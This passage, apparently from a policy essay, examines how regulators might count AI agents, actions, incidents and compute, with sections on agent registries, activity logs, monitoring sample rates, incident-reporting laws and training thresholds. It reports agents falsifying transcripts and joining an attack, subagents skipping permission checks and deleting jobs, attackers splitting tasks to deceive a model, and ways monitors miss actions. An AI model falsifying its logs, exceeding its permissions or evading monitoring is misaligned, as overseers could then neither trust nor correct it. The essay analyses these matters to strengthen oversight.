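Argentina's government has proposed a bill that would allow companies run by AI. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. It would replace the 1972 companies law and add automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make decisions through shared software. The bill would also reduce the state's role in how companies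 organise themselves, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026).

The A-corp is meant to bring AI agents under closer supervision, whereas the Argentine bill is part of a programme of deregulation. iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) describes entities that would use blockchain, a shared ledger with no central operator. Arbel and colleagues advise against building A-corps on blockchain, because blockchain users often want to avoid both governments and identification. They still see the DAO laws of Wyoming and Tennessee as useful precedents, since those states already accept software in place of human management.

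Critics of the Argentine bill raise the problems that a good register is supposed to solve. Muñoz lists concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) say the bill would turn the country into a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

If every automated company must have an identifiable person behind it, a regulator counting agents could add together all the companies one person owns. But if one automated company can own another and the chain never reaches a person, 4,000 such companies would be no easier to group by owner than 4,000 anonymous accounts. The Senate committee resumed its debate in August after a pause (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*), and the proposal was still a bill in late September.

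### What registers can't see

All these schemes depend on someone refusing to deal with agents that have no identifier. A bank can refuse to open an account for such an agent, but the agent can attack a computer without showing an identifier. People who run open-weight models at home can also leave their agents unregistered. Arbel and colleagues point out that some people and businesses, such as buyers of illegal goods or platforms that host AI-generated content without asking where it came from, prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They suggest making businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials share liability for the harm it does. This would help more with ordinary trade than with crime.

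A valid identifier can still belong to the wrong person. If a company paid 100 students $50 each to register an A-corp and hand over the key, it would control 100 A-corps with apparently independent owners for $5,000. Limited liability makes this cheaper, because a student who knows nothing of the company's plans may expect to lose only the small sum invested. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident signed their messages cryptographically, but a signature shows only that the sender had the key. Regulators would also have to look for signs of common control, such as a shared bank account, and penalise people who lend out their identities.

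Privacy limits how much of this checking is acceptable. If every service recorded the same permanent code, the combined records could show that a person's agent had contacted a divorce lawyer, a cancer clinic and a rival employer in one week. Arbel and colleagues say a seller would normally see the A-corp's credential but not the owner's name, as with a payment card. This is hard to reconcile with their public register of owners, where the seller could look up the name. Showing owners' names only to investigators with a legal reason would protect privacy better, but victims and journalists would then need help to use the register.

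*Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer give each person one credential, which could produce a different pseudonym for every online service. A service could then limit each person to one account without learning who anyone was. But because nobody could link the pseudonyms, a regulator couldn't add a controller's 60 agents on one service to the same controller's 60 on another. A rule that counts agents across suppliers needs some authority that can identify which agents share a controller.

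Registering short-lived instances would also create a lot of paperwork. The wholesaler starts 1,584 instances a year. If a clerk spent five minutes registering each one, it would take 132 hours a year, probably longer than checking the invoices by hand. Software could register them automatically, but the central register would soon consist mostly of instances that no longer existed. OpenAI's test alone would have added tens of thousands of entries.

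A more practical arrangement is to register the controller once and let its software issue identifiers to instances as they start. The public register stays small, and the controller or its supplier keeps the detailed list. An inspector who wanted to know how many agents had run in March would have the company's name but would need to get the number from its records or its supplier's.

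## Counting tasks and actions from activity logs

An inspector who knows which company controls a group of agents can ask the company for their activity logs, the automatic records of each agent's steps. But the same logged work can be counted in several ways, and most of the totals change when an engineer restructures the software.

### What a log records

Besides root tasks and runs, a log can record smaller units. A tool call is a single action, such as a search or a payment. A message is text sent between a person and an agent or between two agents. An approval is a person's decision to let an agent take a step. A log can also show how long each instance worked and which transactions it completed, such as a ticket purchase.

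Engineers often record these events using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the record, called a span, for each call to an agent. A span covers one operation from start to finish. It must include the type of operation, such as starting an agent or using a tool, the company that provides the model, and, where the software has them, identifiers for the agent and the conversation. It should also include the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model read and wrote. Recording the text itself is optional.

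Honeycomb, which sells software for reading such logs, tells its customers to put the same conversation identifier on every span in a conversation so that its software can group the work of several agents.

The standard suits engineers better than inspectors. Its list of operations has no entry for human approval, and it gives a purchase the same operation type as a search because both use a tool. TinyFish, an AI agent company, points out that the standard identifies the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

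The standard is also still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. The standard used to record each message as a separate event, but dropped this because long conversations produced too many log entries, so a law that counted those events would have lost its data source.

### One trip, seven units

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon. The assistant starts one subagent for the flight and another for the hotel. Together, the three instances make 30 tool calls. They read the manager's calendar and the company's travel policy, run 13 flight searches and 11 hotel searches, make two bookings, add the trip to the calendar and email the itinerary to a colleague.

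Each subagent asks the manager to approve its choice before it pays. The manager and the agents exchange ten messages: the original request, two sets of instructions, two requests for approval, two replies, two reports and a final answer. The agents work for 15 minutes in total, although the booking takes an hour because the manager is slow to reply.

An engineer could change most of these totals in three ways. The first is to batch the searches, sending the travel site one query for all the flights and one for all the hotels. The second is to have the assistant write one script for all 26 lookups and another for the calendar entry and the email. The third is to divide the same searches among five more subagents, each of which receives instructions and sends back a report.

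| Unit | Original design | Batched searches | Two scripts | Five more subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Tool calls | 30 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Messages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Approvals | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Working time | 15 minutes | Less | Less | Slightly more |
| Completed transactions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The manager gets the same trip in every version, but a duty that starts at 20 tool calls would apply to only two of the versions.

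The number of approvals stays the same in the table, but it would be a bad measure of size. The manager could approve any booking under €900 in advance, which would reduce the count to zero. A threshold based on the number of approvals would therefore encourage companies to remove human checks.

Completed transactions are harder to combine or split, because the airline and the hotel each expect to be paid, although a travel site could sell the flight and room as one package. Counting transactions also leaves out work that ends without one, such as research into a weapon or an attack on another company's computers.

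### Weighting actions by consequence

A rule could score each action by its consequences. Suppose a lookup scores 0, a change the agent can undo scores 1, and a payment or a message to another person scores 5. The trip then scores 16, with one point for the calendar entry, five for the email and ten for the bookings. Batching the searches or adding subagents doesn't change the score.

But someone has to choose the scores. A refundable hotel booking is both a payment and a change the agent can undo. An email with an itinerary would score the same as one that sends a customer list to a competitor. And if lookups score nothing, an agent could read thousands of patients' medical records without adding to the total.

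Scripts cause a further problem, because somebody would have to read each program to find out whether it made one payment or a hundred.

A legislature could limit the judgement needed by giving high scores only to a few clear categories, such as payments, deleting other people's data and using someone else's password. That would leave out some dangerous actions, but inspectors and companies would agree on most of the totals.

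### The EU's count of trading messages

EU financial law already counts automated actions. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines high-frequency trading partly by the large number of messages a firm sends, meaning orders, quotes and cancellations. The definition also requires equipment designed to reduce delays, such as computers placed next to the exchange's own, and a system that decides on individual orders without human intervention.

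The message rate is high if it averages at least two messages per second for any single financial instrument, such as one company's shares, or at least four per second for all the instruments on a trading venue. A firm that trades only with its own money is sometimes exempt from authorisation as an investment firm, but it loses that exemption if it uses high-frequency trading. High-frequency traders must also keep detailed records of their orders, with times accurate to a microsecond, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2022).

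The count excludes instruments without a liquid market and generally covers only trades that a firm makes for itself. Trades for clients also count if the firm has structured them to avoid trading on its own account. Messages from clients who send orders directly to an exchange under the firm's trading code don't count toward the firm's total.

ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017) tells firms to check their activity at least once a month. On request, trading venues must provide an estimate two weeks after the end of each month, based on all messages from the previous 12 months. The firm remains responsible for ensuring that the estimate reflects its actual trading.

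Averaging over a long period makes the result stable but hides bursts. Suppose an exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, 250 days a year, or 7.65 million seconds in total. A firm that sent 10 million messages about one share in a single day, and none for the rest of the year, would average about 1.3 per second, below both limits.

The message count is also a poor measure of effect. An order for ten shares and an order for 10,000 each count as one message. If a firm splits the larger order into 100 "child" orders, it sends 100 messages to buy the same shares. A canceled order counts as two messages, although nobody has bought anything.

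### Lessons from the trading rule

ESMA (2021) reviewed the rule after collecting data from regulators and trading venues. High-frequency trading accounted for about 60% of share trading volume, but no firm had needed authorisation solely because of the rule. High-frequency traders usually had direct access to an exchange, which already required authorisation. The count still mattered for record-keeping.

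About half of the respondents to ESMA's consultation were broadly satisfied with the definition. Many others thought it covered too many firms, and some wanted to exclude trades that hedge a client's business. A few wanted to include trades for clients, arguing that the technology is just as risky when a firm uses it for them.

Respondents also disagreed about whether to update the threshold. ESMA recognised that faster technology was making high-frequency trading harder to distinguish from other automated trading. A couple of respondents suggested higher thresholds or measures that regulators would recalibrate regularly, but others said an adjustable threshold would leave firms uncertain. ESMA proposed no change.

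Counting agents' actions would raise the same disagreements and would be harder to do. An exchange receives every order in a standard format and can supply its own total. But an agent may use dozens of services in a day, and none of them has a complete record of the agent's actions.

The trading rules offer a precedent for AI suppliers. When an exchange member's clients pass their access on to clients of their own, the member must be able to tell the streams of orders apart but does not have to know who is behind each one. A model supplier could similarly keep a separate total for each of its customers' clients without collecting their names.

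### How much agent activity companies monitor

AI companies already have to choose a unit to count when they monitor their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers controls that block dangerous actions and monitoring that checks agents' work afterwards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, lists how much of the company's internal traffic the automated monitors check.

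| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | The response | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The response | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | The prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | The prompt and response | 0.2% |
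| Everything else | The prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of all tokens from agent software reach the monitor that reads both prompts and responses. After further automated checks, people each week review about 50 trajectories (records of agents' work). The company gives more attention to tool calls with significant effects, which is a simple form of weighting.

The share of activity that a company monitors depends heavily on the unit used to count it. Suppose a company has ten runs, nine that use 1,000 tokens each and one that uses 91,000. If it monitors only the largest run, it covers 10% of its runs but 91% of its tokens.

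Outside reviewers use other units. In a three-week test described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) tried to estimate the share of "agentic inference" (the computing used to run agents) that OpenAI monitored. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report.

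Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A regulator that wanted to compare their monitoring would need to specify the unit, because the share of tool calls one company monitors can't be compared with the share of computing another monitors.

Any such percentage also leaves out activity that the company never recorded. The blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitors. The agent started subagents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the subagents because of the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

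### Two ways to review 1,000 actions

Suppose a company reviews every run with more than 200 actions. If one agent completes a task in a single run of 1,000 actions, the company will review all of them, but it will review none if ten subagents carry out 100 actions each in separate runs.

Now suppose the company reviews a random 2% of actions instead. It will review about 20 on average, whether one agent or ten did the work. If k of the actions are harmful, the chance that reviewers see at least one is

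1 − 0.98ᵏ.

| Harmful actions | Chance of seeing one if only runs above 200 actions are reviewed | Chance of seeing one with random review of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 10 | 0% | 18% |
| 50 | 0% | 64% |
| 150 | 0% | 95% |

Random review works well for catching repeated misconduct but poorly for catching a single disastrous action. Detection also depends heavily on the share of actions reviewed. With ten harmful actions, the chance of seeing at least one is 94% if reviewers check a quarter of all actions, but only 2% if they check 0.2%. These figures assume that reviewers choose each action independently and recognise a harmful one when they see it.

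A harmful action can be hard to recognise without context. Deleting a file is harmless if the agent created it a minute earlier, but not if the file contains evidence. Instead of sampling individual actions, reviewers could choose 2% of runs and read each one in full. They would still read an average of 20 actions per task, but 82% of tasks like this one would receive no review.

Scripts weaken random review too. If an agent runs a script that deletes 500 files, the log may contain only one action, which reviewers have a 2% chance of choosing. The company would need to record what the script did, or always review scripts that can delete files.

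### Adding up by root task

The rule for large runs would work better if it added up all the actions that descend from one root task. The total would then be 1,000 no matter how many subagents shared the work, so the company would have to review it. This needs little new technology, because OpenTelemetry can link each operation to the one that started it.

The root task is also closer to what a person decided. The manager asked for a trip, and probably doesn't know or care how many subagents took part. If the hotel subagent books the wrong city, an investigator can follow the links back to the request and see whether the manager, the assistant or the subagent made the mistake.

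But some root tasks never end. If an employee tells an agent to keep the company's website running, every repair for the next five years may trace back to that request. A rule would need to count these tasks over a fixed period, such as 30 days.

Runs can also influence one another across root tasks. In the Hugging Face incident, agents working on separate test problems exchanged messages and joined the same attack. Totaling each root task separately would have missed the group's size.

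The links can also break when an agent uses another company's service that doesn't pass them on, or a company might remove them deliberately. To discourage removal, a regulator could presume that all of a company's unlinked runs on one day belong to the same task, unless the company shows otherwise. Losing the links would then raise the count instead of lowering it.

### When several events are one incident

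Laws on frontier AI require developers to report incidents, but an incident can be as hard to count as an agent. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times with its usual safeguards removed, according to the blog post on Anthropic's report. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets on the internet. They took 19 distinct actions, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. This could count as one incident for the series of tests, two for the developers whose models were involved, ten for the runs, or 19 for the actions.

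The main laws set different deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 days for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the postponed high-risk duties begin |
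| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Since August 2025 |

One incident is enough to require a report under each law, so a developer can't avoid reporting by describing ten qualifying events as one. But whether events are counted as one incident or several can affect whether they qualify. Part of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident".

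Suppose agents running on one developer's model steal $60 million from each of 20 banks without meaningful human oversight. The total loss of $1.2 billion exceeds the limit if the thefts count as one incident, but if they count as 20, each loss is far below the limit. Nobody was hurt, so the parts of the definition that require death or bodily injury wouldn't apply.

Penalties can also depend on the count. New York's law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer fails to report ten related events, the maximum fine could be $1 million if the failures count as one violation, or $28 million if they count as ten.

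Deadlines also give developers a reason to count several thefts as one incident. Suppose a developer subject to SB 53 discovers the first theft on 1 March and the last on 20 March. If each theft qualifies separately, the reports are due between 16 March and 4 April. If the thefts form one incident, the developer might wait until it has found them all before it starts counting toward the deadline. A sensible rule would set the deadline from the first theft discovered and let the developer add the others to the same report later.

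### Incidents with several systems

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the European Commission's draft guidelines on incidents with high-risk systems assume one system and one event, and so overlook harm that builds up or arises when several systems interact.

One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended, with no obvious malfunction to report. Another is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and market value fell by almost a trillion dollars within minutes.

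In another example, state-linked attackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack critical industries. They split the work into tasks that looked harmless and did not tell Claude what the tasks were for. They did this to deceive the model rather than to stay below a legal threshold. Fernández Ashman and colleagues say that the attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft, because the harm came from many tasks together.

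They wanted the Commission to change the guidelines before August 2026, when they expected the guidelines to take effect, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties. They also asked for a way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents. These reports would also help with counting, because two banks that lose money to the same agents may each know only about their own loss.

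A report could group events into one incident if they share a root task, a controller or a method of attack, and then list the number of runs, actions and victims separately. The regulator could then see how large the incident was without first settling which number was correct. Events that share only a model should probably stay separate, since millions of unrelated people may use the same model.

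### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Providers and the companies that use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act does not require a log to count agents or to link subagents to a root task. It sets more detailed requirements for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

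The Lisbon assistant would probably not be high-risk, so neither the manager's company nor the supplier would have to keep logs of the trip under these provisions. To get action counts from such agents, a law would have to include its own logging duty.

### Cost, privacy and trust

Storage is usually the smaller part of the logging costs that companies may object to. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and each record takes up 2,000 bytes without its text, the log grows by 2 gigabytes a day. Reading the log costs much more, because even a random 2% sample contains 20,000 actions a day. At one minute per action, reviewing them would occupy about 42 people working eight hours each. Automated monitors can do most of this review, but they also make mistakes and cost money to run.

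Privacy is a stronger objection. A full transcript can contain medical details, trade secrets and private messages. The type of action, the time and the identifiers are enough for a simple total. Weighting actions by their consequences is more intrusive because it requires some of the transcript's content.

Anthropic used a privacy-preserving method to analyse about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people, which suggests that researchers can study usage without publishing everyone's conversations. A regulator could accept summaries produced this way for routine reports and ask for transcripts only during an investigation.

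Keeping logs for longer helps investigators but intrudes more on privacy. According to the blog post, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. Some customers had arranged for it to keep no data. If a supplier deleted transcripts after 30 days, an inspector who arrived after three months would find none there, though the customer might still have its own.

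The most serious objection to counting from logs is that the regulated company keeps them. Agents falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident, and French firms declared fewer employees than their social-security records showed. An honest company can also lose records by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off safety filters for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also stopped the system from recording which conversations the filters would have flagged. The transcripts survived, but an inspector counting flags would have found none.

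*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat agents' transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them as carefully as other critical security systems. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to edit its own log or turn off logging.

Outside reviews help, but their value depends on the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers could test Anthropic's reasoning but couldn't establish whether the report's figures were right. Rein and Kaufman had a better chance of finding errors at OpenAI because they could examine the code.

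Trading rules offer a more routine check. ESMA explains that firms using automated trading must compare their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other outside parties, and must do so in real time if the outside party supplies its records in real time. A firm would therefore have to explain any order that the exchange received but that is missing from the firm's log.

For the trip to Lisbon, the airline and the hotel have their own records of the bookings, and the travel site may have a record of the searches. The model supplier has billing records for the tokens. An inspector could compare these records with the company's log, but the company may have the only record of the agent reading its travel policy.

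## Compute as the unit of count

The supplier's bill for the Lisbon trip lists tokens, and each token takes a roughly predictable amount of compute, so a regulator could count compute instead of agents or actions. Compute changes little when a company divides the same work among more agents, and suppliers already meter it because it costs them money. Several AI laws use compute thresholds, but these apply to the compute used to train a model, while the number of agents depends on the compute available to run it.

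### Amounts and rates

One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures an amount of computing, unlike FLOP/s, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

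For training compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula that suits many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

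A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they run. Ten thousand H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, would finish this training in about 26 days at 40% of peak.

Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model. This takes only the first two operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token this model processes.

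### The thresholds in force

Under the EU AI Act's presumption for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run. A notice may therefore be due months before the model is finished. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but the duties apply while the Commission decides. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

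California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because integer operations count, a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies have the heavier duties, which also depend on revenue.

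### Adding up the stages of training

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by treating each stage of its training as a separate project. Suppose it first has a model write synthetic training data, then pre-trains a new model on a huge body of text, and finally improves that model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives feedback. The table gives each stage as a share of the legal threshold.

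| Stage | Share of the threshold | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | 20% | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Pre-training | 60% | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | Counts | Counts |
| Total | 110% | 110%, above the threshold | 90%, or 110% if making the data is part of training |

Cumulative accounting adds up the compute from every stage of a model's development, even when each stage is below the threshold. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of pre-training, including work by others on the provider's behalf, as work on the same model, so renaming the model after each stage doesn't restart the count. If a developer trains two models and merges their weights, it has to add their compute totals together. If it generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and uses the best ten, the compute for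 all 100 counts.

The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests, or for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. It also does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since that data may look like any other text on the internet. Read literally, this rule would let the developer in the table fall from 110% to 90% by publishing its synthetic data. Few developers would want to do this, because it would also give the data to their competitors.

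Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one, is a bigger exception because the compute used to train the original model doesn't count towards the new model's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends allowing for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer uses distillation. A distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train could then count as 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold.

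A compute threshold can also miss a model when a second company does some of the training. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second company used only 31% as much compute as the first. On the one-third test alone, neither company would have the duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission describes the test as indicative, so it could decide otherwise in a particular case.

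California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly covers a developer's work on its own model, but it is less clear whether a company that modifies another company's model must add the compute from the original training to its own total.

Measurement error also matters near the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that providers believe are accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. Such estimates are much less precise than employee counts, although few developers will be so close to the threshold.

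### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the main case for training compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm, whether through misuse or because people rely on them more. Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the threshold generally gets a weaker, less dangerous model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold also spares small developers.

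They thought compute should identify models for a closer look, and tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions a developer must take. Sara Hooker, a researcher, argued the same year that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds would soon be obsolete. Their answer to her was that an imperfect proxy can still be a useful first filter if a second check follows.

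The second check helps with harmless models that the filter catches, but not with dangerous ones that it misses. The size of both groups depends partly on the age of the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the largest would take 6.4 × 10²⁶ in 2026, and many ordinary models would have passed the old level. Developers also need less compute over time to reach the same performance. In image recognition, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to a study cited in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. At that rate, a model as capable as the 2023 one would take only 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. A fixed threshold therefore covers too many models if the law is meant for the most advanced ones, and too few if it is meant for a fixed level of danger.

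Both positions date from 2024, and events since then have favoured the critics on several points. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to be above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that year, and none was known to be above 10²⁶. By October 2025, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimated that xAI had used about 10²⁶ FLOP just to improve its Grok 4 model after pre-training.

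Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Grok 4 undermines that recommendation, because xAI reportedly used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Counting pre-training alone would therefore miss about half the total, so the EU and California were right to include later stages. But Ord adds that the extra training doesn't seem to have improved the model much, so a cumulative total can also exaggerate a model's capability.

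Governments have been slow to respond. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Mayer Brown's account of the July amendments to the Act lists no change to the threshold.

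By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can also stay below a training compute threshold by making a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically allows a developer to reach the same performance with about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They note that these figures come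 from experiments that were not designed to measure this tradeoff.

The trade saves computing only up to a certain number of answers. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer (about 5,000 tokens for the model with 100 billion parameters), while a rival takes 10²³ FLOP to train but 10¹⁸ FLOP per answer. The rival uses less computing in total until it has given about ten million answers. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, but someone who wanted help with a single attack never would. The training threshold is therefore weakest against people who need only a few very good answers.

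This has already happened to some extent. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons before it answers, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Caparelli Piochi points out in the 2026 conference poster *The Inference Gap* that it still matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Ord warns that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute, though he adds that performance often stops improving well before that.

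Pistillo and Villalobos want lawmakers to take inference into account when they apply training thresholds. Caparelli Piochi would require providers to declare the maximum reasoning their systems allow per model call, and to test for dangerous abilities at that level. The tests are a good idea, and Ord notes that the EU's voluntary code already asks developers to consider inference compute. But a limit on each call would not limit the total reasoning of an agent, which can make hundreds of calls. If the declared maximum is 10¹⁶ FLOP, an agent that needs 10¹⁸ can spread its reasoning over 100 calls.

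### From compute to agents

Training compute is a poor measure of how many agents are running, because a model's total stays the same however many instances run. The two are loosely connected, since a developer able to train a large model usually has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. This connection does not hold for open-weight models, which run on other people's chips.

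The speed available for inference is a better guide. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 50 tokens a second. (Many models use only some of their parameters at a time, and the calculation includes only the active ones.) One instance needs about

2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 50 tokens per second = 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Computers that deliver 10²⁰ FLOP/s could therefore run

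10²⁰ ÷ 10¹³ = 10⁷,

or ten million instances, if no capacity went to waste. Together they would use as much computing in 28 hours as it took to train a model at the EU threshold.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Instances that 10²⁰ FLOP/s supports |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| The chips achieve 30% of their peak speed | 3 million |
| 10 billion active parameters | 100 million |
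| 500 billion active parameters | 2 million |
| 500 tokens a second | 1 million |
| Each instance also reads ten new tokens for every one it writes | About 900,000 |

Changing several assumptions at once widens the range further. With 10 billion parameters and 20 tokens a second, the same computers could run 250 million instances. With 500 billion parameters, 200 tokens a second and only 20% of peak speed, they could run 100,000. The calculation also omits the extra computation needed for very long histories, which would lower the number, and the time agents spend waiting for websites or people, which would raise it. Because the result varies so much, Li and Bye had to specify an efficient model for their estimate of 1.9 billion sessions.

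Longer reasoning reduces the number of useful copies. In Ord's example, a developer improves performance by using 100 times more inference compute on each task, so the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks in the same time. If each task takes 100 simultaneous attempts, the ten million instances can work on 100,000 tasks at once. If each instance instead reasons for 100 times as long, they can still work on ten million tasks at once, but each task takes 100 times as long. Either way, a count of instances would still be ten million, even though they complete 99% less work.

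Compute doesn't convert into a reliable number of agents, so a law that set a limit of "10,000 agents or the equivalent in FLOP/s" would have to specify a model size and a speed for the conversion. Those figures would probably be out of date within a few years. It would be simpler to set the threshold in FLOP or FLOP/s and not mention agents.

### Proposals to cap and meter running compute

No law in the earlier table limits the compute a company uses to run its models. The most specific proposal for such a limit is in *How to not build AGI*, part of a longer essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Aguirre wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by capping the compute used for training and inference.

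| | Training compute | Running compute |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Prohibited | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

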